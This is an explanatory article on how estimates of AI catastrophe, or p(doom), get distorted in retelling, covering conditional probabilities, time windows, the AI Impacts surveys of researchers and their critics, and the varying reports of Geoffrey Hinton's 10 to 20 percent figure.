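# How estimates of AI catastrophe change between the expert and the public

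## What an estimate of AI catastrophe states

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Researchers, AI company executives and forecasters have given such estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists twelve, ranging from 0 percent for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Most people see these numbers in a newspaper sentence like "Expert says 20 percent chance AI wipes out humanity."

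A reader of that sentence cannot tell which event the expert meant, by what date, or on what assumptions. The reader also cannot tell what question the expert was answering, when the expert answered it, whether the 20 percent already takes colleagues' views into account, or whether it is one person's estimate or the median of a group's.

Many people who estimate the chance that AI "wipes out humanity" include more than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible civilizational collapse can leave people alive, but without the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses influence over its own long-term course, which under the paper's definition could happen even to a population that survives and prospers.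 Someone may well think that disempowerment is likely and extinction very unlikely.

The meaning of an estimate also depends on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which each participant in one part saw one of three versions of a question. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first. All three put extinction and disempowerment together, so an answer to any of them is not a probability of extinction alone.

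The median answer to the version without a date was 5 percent, meaning that half of the respondents answered at least that high. A median alone doesn't show how much a group agrees. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers ran from 0 to 100 percent. That paper put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent.

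The date of an estimate matters because the evidence changes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said the world underlying these estimates had changed dramatically in just a year. Yet it set a figure from that week beside a year-old figure from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and undated figures from Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk.

### The term p(doom)

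The informal name for a person's estimate of AI catastrophe is p(doom), where p stands for "probability of". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. He was wondering why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as an inside joke in its early days.

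Estimates of AI catastrophe appeared in the press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. By early May, *Fortune* had put an estimate of AI takeover in the headline of Bove (2023), *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. In July, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had for months been offering predictions under the name "P(doom)". In December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained the expression as tech slang.

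The term "p(doom)" has no agreed meaning. King (2024) lists some of the possibilities in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the chance that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), assuming someone does. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite future. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* observes that the term can mean either the probability that a bad outcome will happen or the probability that it is already inevitable, and thinks people usually mean the first.

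A comment on King's essay describes two people who use p(doom) to mean different things. Alice gives hers as 90 percent, meaning disempowerment. Bob also thinks disempowerment very likely, but he takes the term to mean extinction. He asks her why AIs would kill everyone and gives his own p(doom) as 5 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of eighteen, although they hardly disagree about how likely disempowerment is. They never get to their real dispute, which is whether having AI would justify disempowerment. King would stop using the term p(doom).

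### Numbers without a record behind them

A p(doom) of 20 percent is a subjective probability, according to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*. It measures how strongly someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe, not how often one has happened in past cases. No records exist from which to calculate such a frequency. In 1662, by contrast, the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute points out that anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation.

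For most events, the standard way to give such a degree of belief a definite meaning is to imagine a bet. A person who thinks rain is 20 percent likely should pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* rejects this method for an apocalypse. A ticket that pays out when everybody is dead is worthless, however probable the event. Checking estimates afterwards does not help much either, since a future without catastrophe is compatible with both an estimate of 2 percent and one of 50 percent.

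Grey and Segerie add that there is no standard method for making the estimate. Two people may both answer "10 percent" when one has reasoned at length and the other has guessed. According to Axios, 10 percent can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while an airline passenger told of a 10 percent chance of a crash would get off the plane.

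The numbers still have meaning. A person's degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability, and a reader can use those rules to check a retelling against the original.

### Conditional, joint and overall probability

A hypothetical forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050. If that happens, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe by the same date. By "catastrophe" she means extinction or permanent disempowerment. If nobody builds it, she expects no AI catastrophe.

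Her 20 percent is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing on the assumption of another, written P(catastrophe given superintelligence). The assumption is the condition. The joint probability is the chance that both things happen, and she gets it by multiplying:

P(superintelligence and catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The overall probability of catastrophe takes in every way the future could go, with no condition left standing. She weights each branch by its likelihood and adds:

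P(catastrophe) = (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.10

The joint and overall figures agree here only because she put the chance of catastrophe without superintelligence at zero. If she had put it at 2 percent, to allow for catastrophe from weaker systems, the overall figure would be 11 percent and the joint figure would still be 10 percent.

An expert might think that superintelligence arrives in 50 of 100 possible futures, and that 10 of those 50 end in catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 20 percent if superintelligence arrives (10 in 50) and 10 percent overall (10 in 100). Both figures describe the same view, and a journalist can accurately report either, as long as the 20 percent is reported with its condition.

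Leaving the condition out of a conditional estimate distorts it more when the condition is unlikely. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if superintelligence is built. If they are 90 percent sure it will be built, their overall estimate is 18 percent, and a headline that reports 20 percent without the condition is nearly right. If they give it only a 10 percent chance, their overall estimate is 2 percent, and the same headline overstates it by a factor of ten.

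Real estimates can have more steps. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the overall probability as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives at all, p₂ the chance that AI then takes over, p₃ the chance that the AI in control is badly aligned with human interests, and p₄ the chance that even a well-aligned one resists correction. If these are 50, 50, 20 and 25 percent (invented numbers), the overall chance of doom is 10 percent. The chance is 20 percent if transformative AI arrives, and 40 percent if AI also takes over. The same opinion can therefore be accurately reported as 10, 20 or 40 percent, depending on which events are assumed.

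Conditional estimates are useful in their own right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that deliberately asked for estimates of many risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. The organisers chose this approach because comparing scenarios, rather than combining them into an overall figure, helps to isolate the extra danger from rapid progress.

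### The time window

Growiec and Prettner also insist on a time horizon, because the same yearly risk produces different totals over different periods. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the same every year and comes to 20 percent over 30 years. Then the yearly risk r satisfies (1 − r)³⁰ = 0.8, so r is about 0.74 percent. That yearly risk gives a risk of about 7 percent over ten years and about 52 percent over a century. Three experts who give estimates of 7, 20 and 52 percent could therefore agree on the yearly risk and differ only in the period they have in mind.

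The conversion works only if the yearly risk is constant, and there is no particular reason to expect that of AI. The danger might be concentrated in the few years after superintelligence arrives. A 20 percent risk over 30 years could mean anything from zero to 20 percent over the first ten, depending on how much of the risk falls in that decade, so a reader cannot work out the ten-year figure from the 30-year figure alone.

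### How a number changes in the retelling

The table lists the few ways of getting an estimate wrong, with each applied to the invented forecaster.

| Change | Her view | The retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a condition | 20 percent, if someone builds superintelligence | "20 percent chance of AI catastrophe" |
| Adding a condition | 10 percent overall | "10 percent chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence" |
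| Transposing a conditional | Given superintelligence, 20 percent chance of catastrophe | "Given an AI catastrophe, 20 percent chance that superintelligence caused it" (she would put this at 100 percent) |
| Swapping the event | 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | "10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" |
| Changing the window | 10 percent by 2050 | "10 percent within a decade" |
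| Turning one view into a group's | One forecaster's 10 percent | "Forecasters see 10 percent risk" |

Several of these changes can happen at once. If the newspaper sentence about the expert and the 20 percent were about her, it would leave out the condition and the date and replace the event with a different one.

The condition on an estimate is often in a short phrase that is easy to leave out. In the article by Bove, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano speaks of a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. A quotation that ends at "doom" omits the condition. Rewording a survey question can also add a condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted a question Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Before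 the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the researchers. The paper lists the added parenthesis as one likely reason for the gap, along with a self-selected audience, a different way of recording answers and the more than two years between the surveys, so the effect of the one word is unknown.

It is easy to find reports that attach an expert's probability to a different event. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave probabilities of extinction or severe disempowerment. Grey and Segerie report the average for the 100-year version as "extinction risk", though they later warn that definitions of doom vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on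 the scale of human civilization", which civilization might recover from. Axios quoted his later, vaguer estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", but presented it as echoing a colleague's estimate of human extinction. The quotation is accurate, but a reader who skims the percentages will still take it for a one-in-four chance that everyone dies.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gave his own view that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that "AI researchers" had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in that time. The plural is partly justified, because Hubinger was backing up another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had raised the alarm in public. But the article attributed one person's estimate to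 AI researchers in general and left out the figure.

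## The surveys of AI researchers and the claim that half of them fear extinction

Many of the figures that newspapers attribute to "AI researchers" come from one series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace. The project has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect various advances and how good or bad they expect the consequences to be.

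AI Impacts ran the first survey in 2016, with 352 respondents. In 2022 it contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, took part. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, contacted about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

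AI Impacts has also published a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although it lists 2,778 respondents for its 2023 survey. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts still said the 2024 results would come "soon", and papers from 2025 and 2026 continue to cite the 2023 figures.

### What the researchers were answering

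AI Impacts had too many questions to ask everyone all of them, so it showed most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it, so a low count for one question does not mean that people refused to answer it.

AI Impacts asked every respondent to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents were then asked to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later in the survey, each respondent also got one of the questions about extinction or severe disempowerment. AI Impacts wrote two of these for the 2022 survey, because "extremely bad" had come to seem ambiguous, and added the version with a hundred-year limit in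 2023.

| Outcome | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10 percent, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from human inability to control advanced AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
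| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | not asked | | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Fewer respondents gave a probability of 10 percent or more on the "extremely bad" question than on the questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, though one would expect the reverse. The "extremely bad" question covers more outcomes, and respondents could assume that very powerful machines will arrive. That assumption should not lower the chance of catastrophe, unless someone thinks AI is more dangerous if such machines never arrive. Respondents may have given the "extremely bad" outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes.

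A catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Yet in both years the median answer to the question about control was twice the median for the broader question. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird and suggested that it may have arisen because different people got the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent.

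Suppose 100 people answer, favouring round numbers. If 53 of them say 5 percent or less and 47 say 10 percent or more, the median is 5 percent. If four people then move from 5 to 10, the median doubles to 10 percent. The 2023 figures are similar, with 47 percent of one group and 51 percent of the other giving at least 10 percent. For groups the size of the 2023 groups, chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in ten.

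Nobody saw both questions, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. But the gap was in the same direction in 2022 and 2023, so chance may not fully explain it. The control question describes one way the catastrophe could happen, and psychologists have found that people sometimes judge a specific story more probable than the broader event that includes it. Whatever the reason, a writer can double the researchers' estimate by choosing one question over the other, based on a difference of four people in a hundred.

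### Half of researchers, and the airplane

If the median answer is 10 percent, then half of the respondents answered at least 10 percent. The 2022 survey became famous in that form. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, said in a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma* that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. They compared this to boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Later that month they repeated the comparison in a *New York Times* essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The three wrote that over 700 people had been surveyed, and they mentioned disempowerment in parentheses.

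Only 162 of the 738 respondents answered the question about control, so "half of AI researchers" was about eighty people. The proportion was still roughly right. Of the much larger group who answered the "extremely bad" question in 2022, 48 percent gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance. In the larger 2023 survey, that share ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on the question, which AI Impacts summarised as "a third to a half". "Half" is at the top of that range, and it describes only those who responded, who may differ from researchers in general.

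The airplane comparison distorts the result more than the word "half" does. A plane crash happens on a particular flight and kills the passengers, whereas the survey question about control of AI had no date and included outcomes that people might survive. The comparison also leaves out what the other researchers think. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of zero, and in 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

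Harris and Raskin's plane comparison fairly conveys how large a 10 percent risk is when everyone's life is at stake, but it also gives that figure an authority that the survey's own paper disclaims. A passenger could reasonably stay off a plane because half of the engineers who built it gave a warning, even without crash statistics, since engineers know the aircraft and there is a long record of how aircraft fail. A warning from AI researchers is comparable only if they know as much about how AI might cause a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* claims much less for them. It says that the respondents were experts in AI and not in forecasting, that no established method exists for making such judgments well, and that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

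### Five percent of what

AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, and many outlets reported them as a 5 percent chance of human extinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But the question about losing control had a median answer of 10 percent, and the 5 percent figure was the answer to a different question. Gizmodo also reported that roughly half of the researchers who were optimistic on balance gave a "non-zero possibility" of human extinction. The survey found that 48 percent of these researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, so the share who gave more than zero must have been at least that large.

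Other outlets mistook the median for the mean. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported "an average estimate of 5%", and IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported a "mean prediction" of 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean answer to that question was 16.2 percent. A few very high answers raise a mean but hardly affect a median. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 95, for example, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14. For the hundred-year version of the question, Grey and Segerie chose the mean, 14.4 percent, where the median was 5. A reader who saw both figures without the labels "mean" and "median" would probably conclude that two surveys disagreed.

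A reader can also mistake the median for a head count and conclude that only 5 percent of researchers expect a catastrophe. Grace warned against this in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), pointing out that 5 percent of people expecting extremely bad outcomes would be much less alarming than a median estimate of 5 percent.

In 2022, 9 percent of respondents thought extremely bad outcomes at least 50 percent likely, up from 3 percent in 2016. This is the closest figure in the data to a count of researchers who expect disaster. The share who consider disaster a serious possibility depends on what probability counts as serious. With a threshold of 10 percent, it was 48 percent of respondents in 2022 and 38 percent in 2023.

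### The missing disempowerment

Most retellings, including those by Gizmodo and IT Brew, leave out the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". IFLScience kept the phrase. TIME shortened it but kept the meaning, reporting that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

The researchers' own write-ups shortened the wording to "extinction" before journalists did. In her August 2022 post, Grace wrote of the "median chance of human extinction from AI in general" and gave the full wording only in a footnote. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* uses the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", although the questions under it all include disempowerment. A reporter working quickly from either text could easily mention only extinction.

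The effect of the omission is hard to judge because AI Impacts never asked about extinction alone. In 2023 Grace guessed that much of what respondents meant by "extremely bad" was disaster on the level of extinction, since they had given similar answers to the more explicit questions. But those questions also included disempowerment, so the answers could not show how many people had literal extinction in mind. AI Impacts acknowledged in October 2025 that it was unclear how much of the probability belonged to literal extinction, and that there was some evidence the share was low, since some respondents had mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. It added that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead, perhaps more than one would expect, because "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

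The full result fits in one sentence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a policy proposal that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, reports that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, "conditional on the development of AI that can outperform humans on all tasks". That sentence uses the survey's own words for the outcome and includes the threshold, the share of respondents and the condition. A writer who wanted to alarm readers could have cited the 51 percent from the control question instead.

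### Objections to the surveys

Accurate reporting of the surveys would be of little use if the surveys themselves were flawed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several researchers' complaints soon after the 2023 results came out.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. If respondents must assume this, he argued, almost any result can support an alarming conclusion. The objection has force against the "extremely bad" question, and against anyone who reports the answers to it without the assumption. It has less force against the other three, which include no such assumption and drew higher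 answers. (Respondents did reach them only after other questions about very powerful machines.)

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that AI Impacts had asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Van Erven is right that engineers and regulators can learn very little about what to prevent from an estimate that doesn't specify a mechanism, but the estimate can still show what researchers believe.

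Some critics also suspected the funders, because supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its effort into reducing existential risk from AI, have paid for part of AI Impacts' work. AI Impacts answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of slanting results on purpose, but it doesn't address the more modest point that people who worry about extinction are more likely to run a survey about it.

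#### Who did not answer

The most serious statistical objection concerns the 85 percent of researchers who did not respond in 2023. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had often not opened the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also noted that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

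If researchers who would give at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment were twice as likely to respond as everybody else, they would make up only about 31 percent of those invited, compared with 47 percent of respondents. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If researchers with that view had been twice as likely to respond, their share of those invited would be about 41 percent, and the median would fall below 5 percent.

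AI Impacts has evidence that the bias was smaller than this. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have known they would be asked about it when they decided whether to take part. Of those who answered any questions, 95 percent finished the survey, so the questions about extinction probably did not put many people off. Seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes, which counts against part of Mitchell's worry. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall.

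So committed campaigners did not produce the 5 percent. But among people who had hardly thought about the matter, those who felt vaguely uneasy may have been more willing to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about the future of AI than those who found the subject silly. Checking this would require answers from the people who didn't respond. In 2024 AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, but only twelve did. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. As a better test, AI Impacts suggests paying some of the invited researchers far more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ.

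The 15 percent response rate is not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent and would predict around 10 percent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. However, a normal response rate does not rule out bias.

#### Whether the answers mean anything

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis", and some of the results support him. AI Impacts asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and another group when they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the dates should be close together, and they are nearly seventy years apart. Researchers whose answers depend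 so heavily on wording may not have a settled probability of extinction for a survey to discover. (In another study, members of the public gave vastly lower estimates when the scale for answering changed.)

AI Impacts agrees that the answers are rough and advises against acting on the exact numbers. It defends the surveys because they refute the claim, once common, that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, even if every forecast in them is poor. This seems right. The results are fairly good evidence that many AI researchers do not rule out a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that the chance of one is 5 percent and not 1 or 20.

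AI researchers can look unworried about extinction when a survey asks which risk worries them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3 percent were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. More than 4,000 researchers took part, though AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4 percent. This finding is compatible with the 5 percent median, because someone can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have felt that way. In 2023, 86 percent of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed.

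### How the number depends on who is asked

Other groups' estimates range from well under 1 percent to about 50 percent. The lowest in the table below comes from superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding record of predicting near-term events.

| Who answered | Event | Time window | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
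| 15 experts on existential risk, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 4.75% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
| 89 members of a Harvard audience, March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 40–60% |

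The first three medians in the last column are for extinction alone, and the rest also include disempowerment. Because the groups estimated different events, the column is not a ranking of how worried each group is.

The 59 leaders answered before attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Their question did not mention AI, so their 25 percent figure includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that might end or permanently disempower humanity. Most of them were probably thinking mainly of AI, but a headline giving "AI safety leaders" a 25 percent p(doom) would wrongly imply that the question covered only AI. They also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, though not necessarily a bad one. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if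 humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

This survey's sample is also skewed by selection. People who think a catastrophe very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing one, and the organisers published answers only from attendees who consented. The survey is therefore useful for learning what the people who run AI safety organisations believe, but it cannot show that informed people in general would reach 25 percent. Even within this group, the estimates ran from 5 to 95 percent.

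Selection was even clearer at Harvard, where about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Half of those in the matched sample worked outside academia, and only 9 percent were faculty or academic researchers. Their estimates were already high before Soares spoke, and afterwards the median rose to between 60 and 80 percent. The increase came mostly from people who knew little or a moderate amount about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

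The form of the question may also have raised the Harvard audience's answers. They chose among seven ranges, only one of which was below 5 percent and five of which were above 20, whereas the AI researchers could write in any number. The added condition about unimpeded companies may have raised the audience's answers further.

Before the talk, 93 percent of the matched participants at the same event agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed with the same statement. Because the wording was identical, this comparison gives a better idea of how unusual the audience was.

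## Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent"

Newspapers often report that Geoffrey Hinton sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and US senators have used his figure too. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI. He has talked about the risk in many interviews since 2023, but he has not always meant the same event.

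| Date | Occasion | Event | Hinton's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | AI "just wiping out humanity" | Between "naught percent and 100 percent"; "not inconceivable" |
| June 2024 | Talk at METR | The existential threat from AI | More than 50% on his own view; 10 to 20% allowing for other people's |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | An AI apocalypse | "Not really, 10% to 20%" |
| April 2025 | CBS | AI will "take over" | 10 to 20%, a "wild guess" |
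| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | AI killing everyone | 10% is not unreasonable, but nobody knows how to estimate it |
| October 2026 | *The Guardian* | A serious risk from AI | He was not predicting anything specific |

### Declining to give a number

In March 2023, Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked Hinton whether he could put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed and said the chance was between "naught percent and 100 percent". He then said it was "not inconceivable", and that this was all he would say.

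News articles quoted "not inconceivable", often without its context. A forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, transcribed the exchange to restore it. Just before the question, Hinton said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them, and just after it he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". The post concluded that Hinton seemed more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control, and suggested that he might have had a number in mind that he didn't want to state on the record.

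That second guess is plausible, since Hinton was still working for Google. By early May he had left to talk about the technology's potential dangers, CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he gave his first figure that same year, a chance of about 10 percent that AI has catastrophic consequences for humanity.

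### Two estimates in one answer

Speaking in June 2024 at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Hinton said he thought the risk was more than 50 percent. He said he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that 10 to 20 percent was a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

The first figure is Hinton's independent impression, based only on his own reasoning. The second is his all-things-considered estimate, which also takes into account what other informed people think. A person can sincerely hold both. If colleagues have seen the same evidence and reached much lower numbers, that is some reason to suspect a mistake in one's own reasoning, even if one can't find it.

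Hinton's adjustment was large. If his own estimate was 55 percent and the people he knew averaged 5 percent (both numbers are invented), he would have to give his own estimate a weight of one fifth and theirs four fifths to reach 15 percent. Whether that is too modest depends on who they are and how good their judgment is. "Everybody I know" is not a random sample of informed people, and someone whose friends were more worried would have reached a higher figure by the same reasoning.

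*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only Hinton's higher figure, "more than 50 percent". It accurately calls this one of his "personal estimates", but leaves out the 10 to 20 percent he gave in the same answer and his reason for normally giving that lower number. Most newspapers print only the 10 to 20 percent, without mentioning that Hinton's own reasoning points to a risk of more than 50 percent.

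### "Not really"

In December 2024 an interviewer on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. He answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Sajid Javid, a former chancellor and the programme's guest editor, remarked that Hinton's estimate was going up. "If anything," Hinton replied, and added that people had never before had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

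*The Guardian* reported on 27 December that Hinton had "shortened the odds" of AI wiping out humanity over the next three decades. But when asked whether he had changed his estimate, Hinton said "not really", and he had given the same 10 to 20 percent range at METR six months earlier.

The paper had some grounds for reading his answer as an increase. The question gave a figure of 10 percent, and a range of 10 to 20 percent is higher. Javid also heard it as an increase, and "if anything" is most naturally short for "if anything, yes". Hinton seems to have meant that his view was much the same and that any movement was upward. "Hinton stands by his estimate" would have been a fairer headline, and a reporter could have added that he was leaning higher. Reports of an increase have persisted, and in October 2026 凤凰网 still wrote that he had raised his number a year after first giving it.

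### The thirty years

*The Guardian* gave the three-decade period in its own words. In the answers it quoted, Hinton set no date for the 10 to 20 percent. He mentioned 20 years for a different event, saying that most experts thought AI smarter than people would probably arrive within that time.

The thirty years may come from the interviewer's question, which the paper paraphrased, or from Hinton's old forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. In August 2025 a CNN story, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reported that he used to expect AGI in 30 to 50 years and now thought five to 20 years a reasonable bet. It's unclear from the quotations which explanation is right, but Hinton doesn't give a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within thirty years in any of them.

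Adding a deadline to the same percentage makes the claim stronger, because a 15 percent chance of catastrophe within thirty years doesn't include any risk after that.

Later reports kept the number but varied the period. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of Hinton's talks, gives his estimate as a 20 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years. In June 2026 a small news site, Puresource News, still gave the chance of extinction within 30 years as 10 to 20 percent, without adjusting the period for the time since 2024.

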